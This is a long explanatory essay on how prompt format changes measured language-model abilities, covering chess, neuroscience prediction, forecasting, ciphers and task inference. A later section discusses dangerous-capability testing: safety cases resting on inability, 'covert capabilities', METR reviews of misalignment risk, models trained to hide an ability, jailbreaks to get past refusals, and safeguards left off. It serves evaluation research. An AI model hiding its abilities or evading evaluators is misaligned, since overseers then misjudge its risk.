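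The top rating, give or take about 200 points, is typical of a strong club player. More than three years after its release, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is still the highest-rated model that doesn't reason before it moves. It is about 1,000 points above GPT-5.2 without reasoning and more than 2,000 above its chat counterpart, which does worse than random play, presumably because it loses so many games through illegal moves. OpenAI's later models surely contain more knowledge about almost everything else. Either OpenAI trained them on fewer chess games, or their chat training and the usual prompts hide their chess skill, but the ratings aren't enough to tell which.

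Other benchmarks give much lower figures. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, had models play by issuing commands. A model could ask to see the board or a list of legal moves, but it never saw the earlier moves of the game. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, on its low setting, reached a rating of 758. Models without reasoning won an average of 0.7% of their games against an opponent that moved at random, and most of their games ended because they failed to follow the instructions. Performance also varied widely with the format of the conversation. *ChessBench* (2026), an AI-written summary of results from another benchmark, puts Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149, while the hobbyist's list has it at 2178 with high reasoning. The scales and opponents differ, so these gaps do not measure the effect of format, but they show that a chess rating means little unless the set-up is also reported.

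Models may also have become less dependent on game records. GPT-3.5 had trouble with FEN, a notation that gives the position of the pieces but not the moves that led there. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) found FEN effective in preliminary tests of recent models. They then tested models on 559 puzzles, giving each position in FEN with a list of the legal moves. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved about 55%, compared with 6% for the much older GPT-4o mini. Most of the models tested were inexpensive, so the best ones available would probably do better.

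### Telling real findings from altered ones

BrainBench tests whether models can predict the results of neuroscience experiments, a task without the single correct set of rules and enormous number of published games that chess has. Luo and colleagues (2024) describe the test in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took abstracts, the summaries at the start of scientific papers, from the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Experts wrote a second version of each that changed the result but kept the background and methods. For instance, an expert might change a rise in a brain region's activity to a fall.

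The researchers calculated the perplexity of each version instead of asking the models which one was real. Perplexity is another way of expressing the per-token score used for cloze answers. A lower perplexity means the model assigned the tokens higher probability on average, so the version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. This is direct measurement applied to a minimal pair, except that the two versions differ in a scientific finding rather than a grammatical feature.

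On 200 such pairs, the models chose correctly 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for the 171 human experts, who saw both versions and picked one. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. Versions trained for chat or instructions scored lower than their base models, and Chen and Jumelet later found that such versions also scored lower on grammar.

The models could have scored highly because they had memorised the abstracts, so Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the models had seen the texts before and found none. They also gave the models only the sentences that contained the altered result. Accuracy fell sharply, which suggests that the models had been using the background and methods as well. Any clumsy wording in those sentences would still have been visible, so it cannot account for most of the original score.

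It is less clear what the models know. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024), Luo, Sun and Love trained a model of only 124 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience. It matched the human experts, although a model that small probably could not explain an experiment or answer questions about it. It may be enough to learn patterns in how neuroscientists report results. That ability is still useful, and a conversation with the model would not reveal it. But the main study scored every model by perplexity, so it did not test whether the format made a difference, and a large post-trained model might do just as well if asked directly.

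### Number series as text

In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023), Gruver, Finzi and colleagues wrote series of measurements, such as monthly passenger numbers, as strings of digits and had language models continue them. The models received only a long list of numbers, with no description of the data, and had no training in forecasting.

How the researchers wrote the digits strongly affected the forecasts. GPT-3 split long numbers into irregular pieces, so that 42235630 became 422, 35 and 630, and the same digit could mean different things in different tokens. Gruver and colleagues put a space between digits, which made each digit a separate token, and a comma between measurements. They also rescaled the numbers and dropped the decimal point, so 0.123, 1.23 and 12.3 became "1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0". Llama 2 models already treated each digit as a token, and the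 extra spaces made their forecasts worse.

The researchers let the model continue the series many times and took the median as the forecast. The spread of the continuations showed how uncertain the forecast was. They could also convert the probability of a string of digits into a probability density by dividing it by the width of the interval the digits represent. If a model gives "3 7" a probability of 0.02, and that string stands for values from 0.37 to 0.38, the density there is 0.02 / 0.01, or 2.

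The forecasts were about as good as those of purpose-built methods trained on the same series, and sometimes better. GPT-4 could do worse than GPT-3. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to the way GPT-4 split numbers into tokens and to its poorer estimates of uncertainty. They think its later training caused the poorer estimates. Llama 2 chat models also forecast worse than their base versions. Because some of the test series are well known and widely available online, the researchers added a few that were too recent for the models to have seen, and the method still worked.

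The study is better evidence about tokens than about questions and continuations, because it did not compare the digit strings with a plain-language request for a forecast. It also does not show that forecasting needs what a model has learned from language. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan and colleagues (2024) examined three methods that adapt a language model to forecasting through further training. When they removed the language model or replaced it with a simple component, the forecasts usually got no worse. Those methods differ from continuing a string of digits, so the two results are compatible.

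### Stories set in the future

Pham and Cunningham (2024) compared direct questions with requests for stories in a study first titled *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories Set in the Future About the Past*. They used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with training data up to September 2021 and asked about events of 2022. In the stories they requested, the event had already happened. One story was about a family watching the 2022 Academy Awards on television as the presenter announced the winner. In another, Jerome Powell, then head of the US central bank, gave a speech about the year's inflation and unemployment.

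GPT-4 answered each prompt 100 times and did much better when asked for a story than when asked directly. In its stories, it named the right winner in 42% of attempts for Best Actress and 100% for Best Supporting Actor, but it failed on Best Picture. Its economic stories also came closer to the truth when Powell was the speaker.

The sample is smaller than it looks, because a hundred stories about one award are still a forecast of a single event, and there were only a handful of awards. Some of the future winners may already have been favourites in September 2021, and the training data might have contained a few later documents. Pham and Cunningham addressed the second possibility by repeating the test in May 2024, when the models' training data did include 2022. Accuracy then rose, often to 100%, which suggests that the original models had mostly not seen the answers.

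It is also unclear whether the stories made the model better at forecasting or just more willing to answer. A chat model often declines to predict the future when asked, but it can name a winner in a story without making a prediction. If that explains the result, the stories removed a reluctance that post-training had introduced. The request for a story was also an instruction to a chat model, so only the reply resembled an ordinary document.

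The advantage did not appear in a larger test. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested more recent models on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, and asking for a fictional account of the outcome gave less accurate forecasts than asking directly. Newer models are more willing to give a probability when asked, which would remove the main benefit of the fictional account.

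### Recognising an author

Some users report that base models can identify the author of a text. The base version of GPT-4 reportedly identified Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, from a draft he was using it to help write. In another account, a fairly well-known programmer gave the model two paragraphs of an unpublished blog post. After about two rounds of continuation, it produced a link to her repository of drafts, with her name in it.

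The document format would explain why people noticed base models identifying authors. Clues about the author help a model continue a draft, and a byline or link often comes naturally next. Chat models have usually learned to avoid bold guesses about their users. But these reports are anecdotes, and people are more likely to remember and report correct guesses than wrong ones. Both writers also already had a public body of work, and a draft's topic alone can identify a specialist.

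A related ability, inferring personal details about an author from their writing, has been tested under controlled conditions, but with questions rather than continuation. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave chat models comments by 520 Reddit users and asked the models to infer details such as location, age and occupation. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. To find out whether continuation reveals more about authorship than a question does, researchers would need to test the same model both ways on unpublished texts by many authors on similar topics.

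## Why would wording close to training text work better?

Many of the results fit the idea that models do better on text that resembles their training, but they don't explain why. Training may make models better at common tasks and probable answers. Predicting ordinary sentences may already require the knowledge that a test measures. Familiar wording may make it easier to identify the task, or a model may have the right information and fail to express it. These explanations could all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about larger models and about the cases where asking the model works better than direct measurement.

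### Common tasks and probable answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that being trained on next-token prediction (autoregression) still shapes how a model behaves when people use it for something else. They predicted that models would do better at tasks that are common in web text. They also expected better performance when the correct answer is probable as a piece of text, even in tasks with only one right answer, where that probability should be irrelevant.

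A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "How" into "Ipx". Shift ciphers make a good test because the same procedure decodes all 25 possible shifts, but some shifts are much more common than others. Online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea. McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode 100 sentences from a news site for each shift, after telling it the shift and showing it an example. It decoded 82% of the sentences correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It got fewer than 3% right with every other shift, including 2.

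GPT-4 showed the same pattern in other pairs of tasks that seem about equally hard:

| Common task | Accuracy | Rare task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of some words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

Sorting numbers is a useful check because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

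The prediction about probable answers comes from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well the coded text fits a possible answer, and the second is the probability of that answer as a piece of text. Only one answer fits a shift cipher exactly, so the second factor would make no difference for a model that had mastered the cipher. It matters when the model is unsure. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a coded word fits "owl" ten times as well as "own", but "own" is a thousand times as probable after "a bridge of their". "Own" is then a hundred times as probable overall. GPT-4 made this mistake, decoding "owl" as "own" in the sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, it sometimes produced famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to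 be".

When letters were shifted 13 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of scrambled ones. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was not.

In a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because shifting a letter twice brings it back to where it started. Yet GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when it turned coded text into English and only 21% when it turned English into coded text. Improbable text seems to cause more trouble when a model has to write it than when it only has to read it.

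*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and again found that probability affected performance. Because better prompts can raise the scores a great deal, McCoy, Yao and colleagues claim only that rare tasks and improbable answers are harder for models.

Models that reason before they answer have overcome part of the problem. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1. o1 joined second letters almost as accurately as first letters (99.9% and 100%), but used far more reasoning tokens for second letters. The gap between common and rare tasks came back when the tests were harder, for instance when all the words in a list to sort began with "i". The probability of the answer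 still had a large effect. With the shift cipher, o1 decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable.

Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested somewhat newer models on all 25 shifts, using single seven-letter words. GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of the words when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning model o3-mini decoded between 93.6% and 98.4%, depending on its reasoning setting, so rare shifts are no longer much of an obstacle for such models. But single words are easier to decode than whole sentences, and because all the words were probable, the test can't show whether improbable answers are still harder. Today's best models are also well ahead of o3-mini.

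This could explain why a model might continue a sentence better than it answers a question about it, since most sentences appear in text without anyone asking whether they are grammatical. It doesn't explain why small models did so badly when they had to answer with a letter, because "B" is an ordinary answer. Frequency in web text also predicts difficulty only roughly. A shift of 13 was by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3.

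### Tests that amount to finishing a sentence

A few added words can turn some tests into ordinary text. To classify a film review as positive or negative, an evaluator can add "Overall, the film was" and compare the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible" as the next word. Researchers were already using this technique when Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) tried to explain why it works in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*. Informally, they showed that if the next word would reveal the right category, a model that predicts the next word well must already have most of the information needed to classify the text.

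The formal result concerns a simple classifier that gives each word in the vocabulary a weight and adds up the weighted next-word probabilities. It puts an upper limit on the classifier's loss, which measures its errors:

loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

Here τ is the loss that would remain if the classifier had the true next-word probabilities instead of the model's estimates, and B is the largest weight. The term ε is the difference between the model's cross-entropy loss and the lowest possible one, and γ is roughly the share of ordinary text that consists of prompts like those in the test.

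The square root comes from a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. ε is the average, over all text, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true next-word distribution and the model's, which measures how much the two differ. If the test's prompts make up a share γ of the text, the average divergence on those prompts is at most ε/γ, even if all the model's errors fall on them. By Pinsker's inequality, the total absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities is then at most √(2ε/γ) on average. Since no weight is larger than B, the classifier's score changes by at most B times that amount.

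Two of these quantities depend on the wording. τ is small when the continuation naturally reveals the category, and γ is large when the kind of prompt is common. Suppose τ is 0, B is 1 and ε is 0.01. If prompts like those in the test made up all of the text, the limit on the loss would be 0.14. If they made up 1% of it, the limit would be 1.41, which is useless because a classifier that ignores the review and gives both categories equal probability has a loss of only 0.69.

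Most test prompts make up far less than 1% of ordinary text, so the theorem guarantees little about any actual test, though models may still do well. It also assumes that someone fits the weights to labelled examples, which makes the classifier more like a probe than a question. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that a good continuation needs a next word that depends on the answer, which is why the approach works poorly for questions that depend on a list of options, such as the one about poison.

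### A prompt as evidence about the task

A model that has trained on all kinds of text has to work out which kind it is continuing. In 2021, Xie and colleagues proposed that prompting works like Bayesian inference, with the prompt as evidence about which task is under way:

P(task | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | task) × P(task)

On this view, familiar wording helps because it points clearly to one task. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, describe a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then leaves a blank after the USA. The pairs fit both naming a country's capital and naming its largest city, so the answer could be Washington or New York.

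Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that naming capitals is nine times as common in the training text as naming largest cities. The first two pairs fit both tasks equally well, so they leave the odds at 9 to 1. Now add Turkey and Istanbul. This pair might have a probability of 0.95 if the task is to name largest cities and 0.05 if it is to name capitals, since people sometimes get Turkey's capital wrong. The pair therefore multiplies the odds in favour of largest cities by 19, and so does Australia and Sydney:

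| Pairs in the prompt | Odds (capital : largest city) | Probability that the task is "largest city" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 : 1 | 10% |
| Japan–Tokyo, France–Paris | 9 : 1 | 10% |
| The same, plus Turkey–Istanbul | 9 : 19 | 68% |
| The same, plus Australia–Sydney | 9 : 361 | 98% |

An instruction changes the odds in the same way. Suppose the prompt begins "Name each country's main city", and people use that wording ten times as often for capitals as for largest cities. The final odds become 90 to 361, and the probability drops to 80%. Adding one more pair, Brazil and São Paulo, raises it to 99%. With a clear instruction, such as "Name each country's largest city", the model might not need any examples.

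Tong and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the examples distinguish the right task from every alternative, the error from misidentifying the task is at most a constant times e^(−αN), where N is the number of examples and α measures how informative they are. A further error remains because a real model does not perform Bayesian inference perfectly.

Tong and colleagues then consider an instruction that the training text never paired with the task. Bayes' rule gives no useful answer here, because the instruction has a probability of zero under the right task, and no number of examples can make up for that. They assume instead that the strange instruction lies a finite distance from a familiar one. Under that assumption, a single strange instruction counts against the right task by a fixed amount, which enough examples can outweigh. If every example comes with a different strange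 instruction, these amounts add up too, and more examples may not help.

To test this, Qwen3-235B-A22B was given up to 50 addition examples that had the wrong symbol but the correct sums. When every example used "×", the probabilities of the correct digits became steadier as examples were added. When the examples used a random mix of "×", "/" and "−", the probabilities kept fluctuating. This supports the prediction only loosely, since "×" is a familiar symbol and the experiment used a single addition problem. In a separate test, the same model had to name the sport associated with a country. It was right 60.2% of the time after eight examples of distinctive national sports, but only 20.2% after eight ambiguous ones.

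Task inference would also explain why worked examples narrow many format gaps, but models may not identify the task in a single step shared across formats. If a model identified the task and then carried it out, an instruction and a set of examples for the same task should lead to much the same internal activity. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, looked for the 20 attention heads that did most to make a model perform simple tasks such as naming capitals, once with examples and once with instructions. In their main Llama models, only four to seven heads were on both lists. Different heads could still carry the same information, but the result makes a single shared step less likely.

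If familiar wording helps, prompts to which a model assigns higher probability should score better, and Gonen and colleagues found that they tend to. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on multiplication and found that it was right 46% of the time when the numbers were in digits, 39% when they were in lower-case words, and 17% when the words were in alternating capitals, as in "tWo HuNdReD". Alternating capitals are very rare in ordinary text, but they also break into unusual tokens, which may explain part of the drop.

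In the same paper, GPT-4 was better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 when the prompt began by mentioning that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, as task inference would predict. It also improved, though by less, when the prompt began with a sentence telling it to return an answer based on an input. This is harder to explain, because that sentence added no information about the task. A probable prompt is also not always a good one, since a record of weak chess is ordinary text too.

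### Information that gets lost on the way to the answer

A model can also do a task correctly but give the answer in a form that the test doesn't accept. On its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini scored 98.4% at decoding Chen and colleagues' cipher words when the prompt described the task briefly, but 24.6% when the prompt also told it to identify a strategy first. The researchers attribute the drop to wrongly formatted answers.

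Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, looked for such losses inside Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. The models answered yes/no questions about grammar, stereotypes, reasoning, everyday knowledge and false beliefs. The prompt put the instruction before the text, put it after, or replaced it with four worked examples. For each prompt, the researchers trained probes to read the correct judgment from the model's internal activity, both at the text being judged and at the model's answer.

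Changing the prompt shifted the accuracy of the probes by at most 0.7 percentage points in either direction at the text, and by up to 2.2 points at the answer. The information at the answer also tracked how well the models did, with a rank correlation of 0.62, compared with −0.15 for the information at the text. This suggests that models process a text in much the same way whatever the instruction, and that the instruction mainly affects how they use the information when they answer.

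Waldis and colleagues then blocked the flow of information from the instruction to later parts of the prompt. Accuracy fell by 4 points when they blocked it only to the text being judged, and by 58 points when they blocked it to everything that followed, even though the probes could still recover almost as much from the text as before.

The larger drop has limited value as evidence. A fall of 58 points from an average of about 66% puts the models far below the 50% they would get by guessing between "yes" and "no". Most of their replies were therefore probably neither, which is unsurprising when the request for a yes/no answer is no longer available to the model. The correlation of 0.62 may also result partly from how it was measured, because the probes at the answer matched the models' behaviour best in the earliest layers, where the probes may have been detecting the word the model had just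 written.

If the main difficulty is expressing information, training a model to follow instructions should help mostly at the answer. Waldis and colleagues found this pattern, and model size had a similar effect. From the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to the largest, the information grew by 46% at the answer and by 30% at the text.

A base model should also already connect requests with suitable replies, even if it seldom writes them. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained base models on about a thousand good replies with the requests removed. An automated judge then compared these models' answers to real requests with answers from models trained on both requests and replies. The replies-only version of Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4% of the time against the same opponent. Results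 were similar for an OLMo model whose developers had not intentionally included instruction data in its pretraining.

The probabilities the models gave to different replies help to explain this result. The base Llama model gave a higher probability to the right reply to a request than to a reply to some other request 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-trained version. The base model could already match replies to requests, but it probably gave other kinds of text a higher probability than either reply.

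Training on a single kind of text was often enough to make a model give sensible replies to other requests. A Llama model trained only to write poems from their titles did so, and won 22.9% of the comparisons. One trained only on chess games kept producing chess games and won 2.1%. Hewitt and colleagues also raised the base model's win rate to 24.4% without further training, by adding three handwritten rules. These made the model more likely to stop as a reply got longer, made it less likely to repeat words, and changed the probabilities of 15 words and symbols.

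These results show that simple changes can bring out a model's general tendency to reply to requests, but they are weaker evidence that the model has hidden knowledge. A reply about tiramisu usually mentions tiramisu, so matching it to the right request is much easier than answering a hard question correctly.

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, found that instruction-trained models tended to do well on the same tasks that their base versions did well on when given worked examples. They concluded that pretraining limits both kinds of model. But the same pattern would appear if some tasks were harder for every model.

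A test can miss information that a model has if the model fails to express it in its answer, but this doesn't explain why wording close to the training text would help the model express it. All the instructions in Waldis and colleagues' study asked for a yes or no, so it didn't compare questions with continuations.

### Which explanation predicts the reversals?

Some large post-trained models do better when asked than under direct measurement. If the gap arose because models fail at the answering stage, it should shrink with size and instruction training, which strengthen that stage most. But if asking can only lose information, it can at best match the direct score, so the gap shouldn't reverse. This explanation also doesn't fit the clearest reversal in grammar, Gemma 4 31B, which did better when asked mainly because post-training had lowered its direct score.

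Task inference can explain part of that case. A sentence on its own in a chat gives the model little information about what kind of text to predict, while a question states the task. This fits the finding that a short introduction closed part of the gap. The theorem about sentence completion doesn't cover results from asking the model a question. It is consistent with a lower direct score, because it applies only to models that predict ordinary text well, and post-training can make them worse at that.

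The explanation based on training comes closest to predicting the reversals, provided it includes every stage of training, as McCoy and colleagues say a complete analysis must. A post-trained model has trained on many requests and replies, so a question in a chat may be closer to its recent training than an isolated sentence in a chat. This explanation also fits the reversals with emphasised words, because chat models seldom write sentences marked that way.

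But this explanation predicts the reversal in more models than show it. All 23 post-trained models in the multilingual grammar test had presumably trained on questions and answers, yet only two did better when asked. The explanation is also easy to adjust after the fact, by claiming that whichever format won was closer to the training. A fairer test would take a model that does better when asked and train it further on plain documents. If closeness to recent training causes the reversal, the model's direct scores should recover and its lead when asked should shrink.

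## Could dangerous abilities be underestimated for this reason?

AI companies often justify releasing a model partly by arguing that it isn't capable of serious harm. If the wording of a test hides an ability, that argument can be wrong without anyone noticing. A misleadingly low score matters more on a test of weapons knowledge than on a test of grammar, because it could lead a company to release a model with too few safeguards.

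### Safety claims that depend on inability

The *Risk Report* (August 2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that catastrophic harm from its models is unlikely. One of its main claims is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without getting caught. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that these abilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

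METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an assessment of this argument in October. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from misaligned models (models with goals their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

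When limited ability is the main reason to think a model is safe, underestimating its ability weakens the case for its safety. Format is only one of many possible causes of an underestimate, and even a small underestimate can matter if a model is close to a threshold. In November, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

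### Should evaluators test base models?

Some people in AI safety have criticised Google DeepMind for testing post-trained models for dangerous abilities without also testing the base models. They argue that training a model not to show an ability doesn't guarantee that the ability is gone. If trainers reward a chess program for putting up a good fight but punish it whenever it wins, it may become very good at chess and still lose every game. A base model has had no such training. If most of its abilities come from pretraining, they argue, giving it text to continue should reveal them best, just as giving gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct chess records to continue revealed its skill at chess.

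Critics of this proposal reply that developers want their models to write software and complete long tasks, so post-training strengthens these abilities instead of hiding them. They expect base models to do badly on such tasks even with careful prompting. They would rather test a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests.

Their best evidence comes from METR (2024), which wanted to know how much better a model might become after evaluators had tested it. METR turned versions of GPT-4 into agents by connecting each one to a program that let it choose an action, such as running a command, see the result and choose again. The agents attempted 195 tasks, including repairing faulty servers, building simple websites and answering hard science questions with the help of the web. The margins in this table are 95% confidence intervals:

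| Model and set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, simple agent, with a demonstration in the prompt | 5 ± 2% |
| Post-trained GPT-4 (June 2023), simple agent | 30 ± 6% |
| The same post-trained model, with a chat format, more tools and a second model choosing the best of eight proposed actions | 38 ± 6% |

METR estimates the gain from post-training at 26 percentage points, about the same as the gain from switching its most elaborate agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own improvements to the agent added another 8 points, but this gain was not statistically significant.

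The result is good evidence that a quick test of a base model can badly underestimate what the same model will do after post-training, but weaker evidence about the most a base model can do. METR spent only a day or two improving the base model's prompt and says that better results were probably possible. METR also kept some groups of tasks only if an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once, which may have exaggerated the differences between models. And the test gave the base model a log of an agent's commands in METR's own notation, which is not much like the text it was trained on.

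The two sides are also partly considering different abilities. METR's tasks mostly covered things developers want their models to do well, and two cybersecurity tasks counted for just 2% of the score. For something like bioweapons, developers instead use post-training to make the model refuse. Some critics of base-model testing accept that post-trained models may refuse such tasks or not try hard, but they expect a little fine-tuning to fix this. METR notes that dangerous abilities may have more room for easy improvement than the ones it tested, because OpenAI had probably not already optimised for them.

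For long tasks, a helpful-only model is the better choice. For short questions about hazardous facts, a base model is a reasonable extra check, since recalling a fact doesn't require planning or tool use. In both Chen and Jumelet's grammar tests and Luo and colleagues' neuroscience tests, models had higher direct scores before post-training. A helpful-only model has also been through post-training, so it may have lost some of the same accuracy.

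A helpful-only model may also fall short of what an attacker could achieve, because a model that doesn't refuse may still not perform as well as it can. One critic therefore argues that evaluators should fine-tune the model towards an attacker's goal. Another replies that evaluators can get past refusals with worked examples or jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), so fine-tuning is useful for bringing out more ability but isn't needed to stop refusals. The two points are compatible, and Chapman's chess experiment suggests that evaluators who do fine-tune should try more than one format.

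### Base models refuse too

Testing a base model doesn't fully avoid refusals either. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests.

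The base models Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B may have refused harmful requests because they had trained on chatbot replies, which are now common on the web. But the third base model, LLaMA 1 7B, trained on web text from before ChatGPT's release and still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations.

Kissane and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions and called the average difference the refusal direction. When they added this direction to the base models' activity, the models refused more than 88% of the harmful requests. When they removed it from Gemma and Qwen, the refusals almost disappeared, but the same intervention did not work on base LLaMA. In Gemma and Qwen, chat training therefore seems to have strengthened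 a mechanism that already existed.

The prompts had a large effect. In the discussion that followed, someone tested Pythia 12B, an older base model whose training data are public. It refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, though many of these refusals were statements that the model couldn't understand or carry out the request. This is probably partly because assistants in texts often decline harmful requests. One commenter suggested that a base model would write a "henchman" as having fewer scruples.

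An evaluator who puts a harmful request to a base model as a conversation may therefore measure how the model predicts an assistant would behave. Having the model continue a scientific article instead might avoid the problem, because the text contains no assistant to refuse. Kissane and colleagues did not test that. They also warn against relying on the exact refusal rates, because small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a base model writes. A refusal also doesn't prove that the model could have helped. LLaMA's replies were often poor, and sometimes just repeated the instruction.

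### Testing with and without safeguards

Because a model may refuse to answer, it is important to know which version of it a company tested. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish results both with and without safeguards. The version without safeguards should never refuse and be at least about as capable as the released model on harmless subjects. If a company trains a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same stage, no such version will exist, so the company has to make a helpful-only model for the test.

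The two results together suggest what a company can safely do:

| | The released model reliably refuses | The released model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability without safeguards** | Probably safe to offer online or to release openly | Probably safe for now, but later models will need better safeguards |
| **Dangerous ability without safeguards** | Possibly safe to offer online with restrictions, but not to release openly | Not safe to offer until safeguards improve |

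An underestimate moves a model from the bottom row to the top. The mistake could be especially serious if the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, because the company might conclude that it can publish the weights. Anyone could then remove the safeguards, and the company could not take back the copies.

At the start of 2025, few companies published results for their models both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found detailed comparisons from OpenAI for its o1 model. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its models without defining the term, and Google had reported only on models with safeguards. Outside evaluators also mainly tested models with safeguards, perhaps because they lacked access to other versions.

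The same researchers illustrated their proposal in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) with four models, all now obsolete. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions that were harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and recorded how often each model complied:

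| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

For the illustration, they counted accuracy above 60% as dangerous and compliance above 20% as weak refusal, but they stress that both thresholds are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls on the safe side by five points. That margin is smaller than many of the gaps Lee and colleagues measured between the letter and continuation formats in smaller models, so a different format could have put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a different row of the table without any change in its knowledge.

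Companies can also leave safeguards off by mistake or by choice. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, an article about the August report, Constantin (2026) writes that Anthropic's classifiers, which screen for bioweapon-related content, were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Tests run with those classifiers on could not show what the model was able to do in these exchanges.

### Measuring knowledge of hazardous biology

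*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to test hazardous knowledge in more than one format. It examined whether developers can keep a model ignorant of a dangerous subject by removing documents about it from the pretraining data. The researchers built several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on all the data. For others, filters first removed documents with terms common in hazardous biology. A stronger version of the filter removed about 8% to 9% of the documents, and a weaker version let some of them back in during the last stage of training.

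To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Experts chose questions that cover biology related to bioweapons but are not dangerous themselves. A model with this knowledge may still be unable to help anyone make a weapon, so the test is a proxy for the real danger.

Many of the questions were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868.

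They also made a cloze version with length-normalised scores, leaving out 197 questions that make no sense without the options. These are the results (accuracies in per cent):

| Model | Letters, all questions | Letters, the 405 guessable questions | Letters, the other 868 | Cloze, 1,076 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
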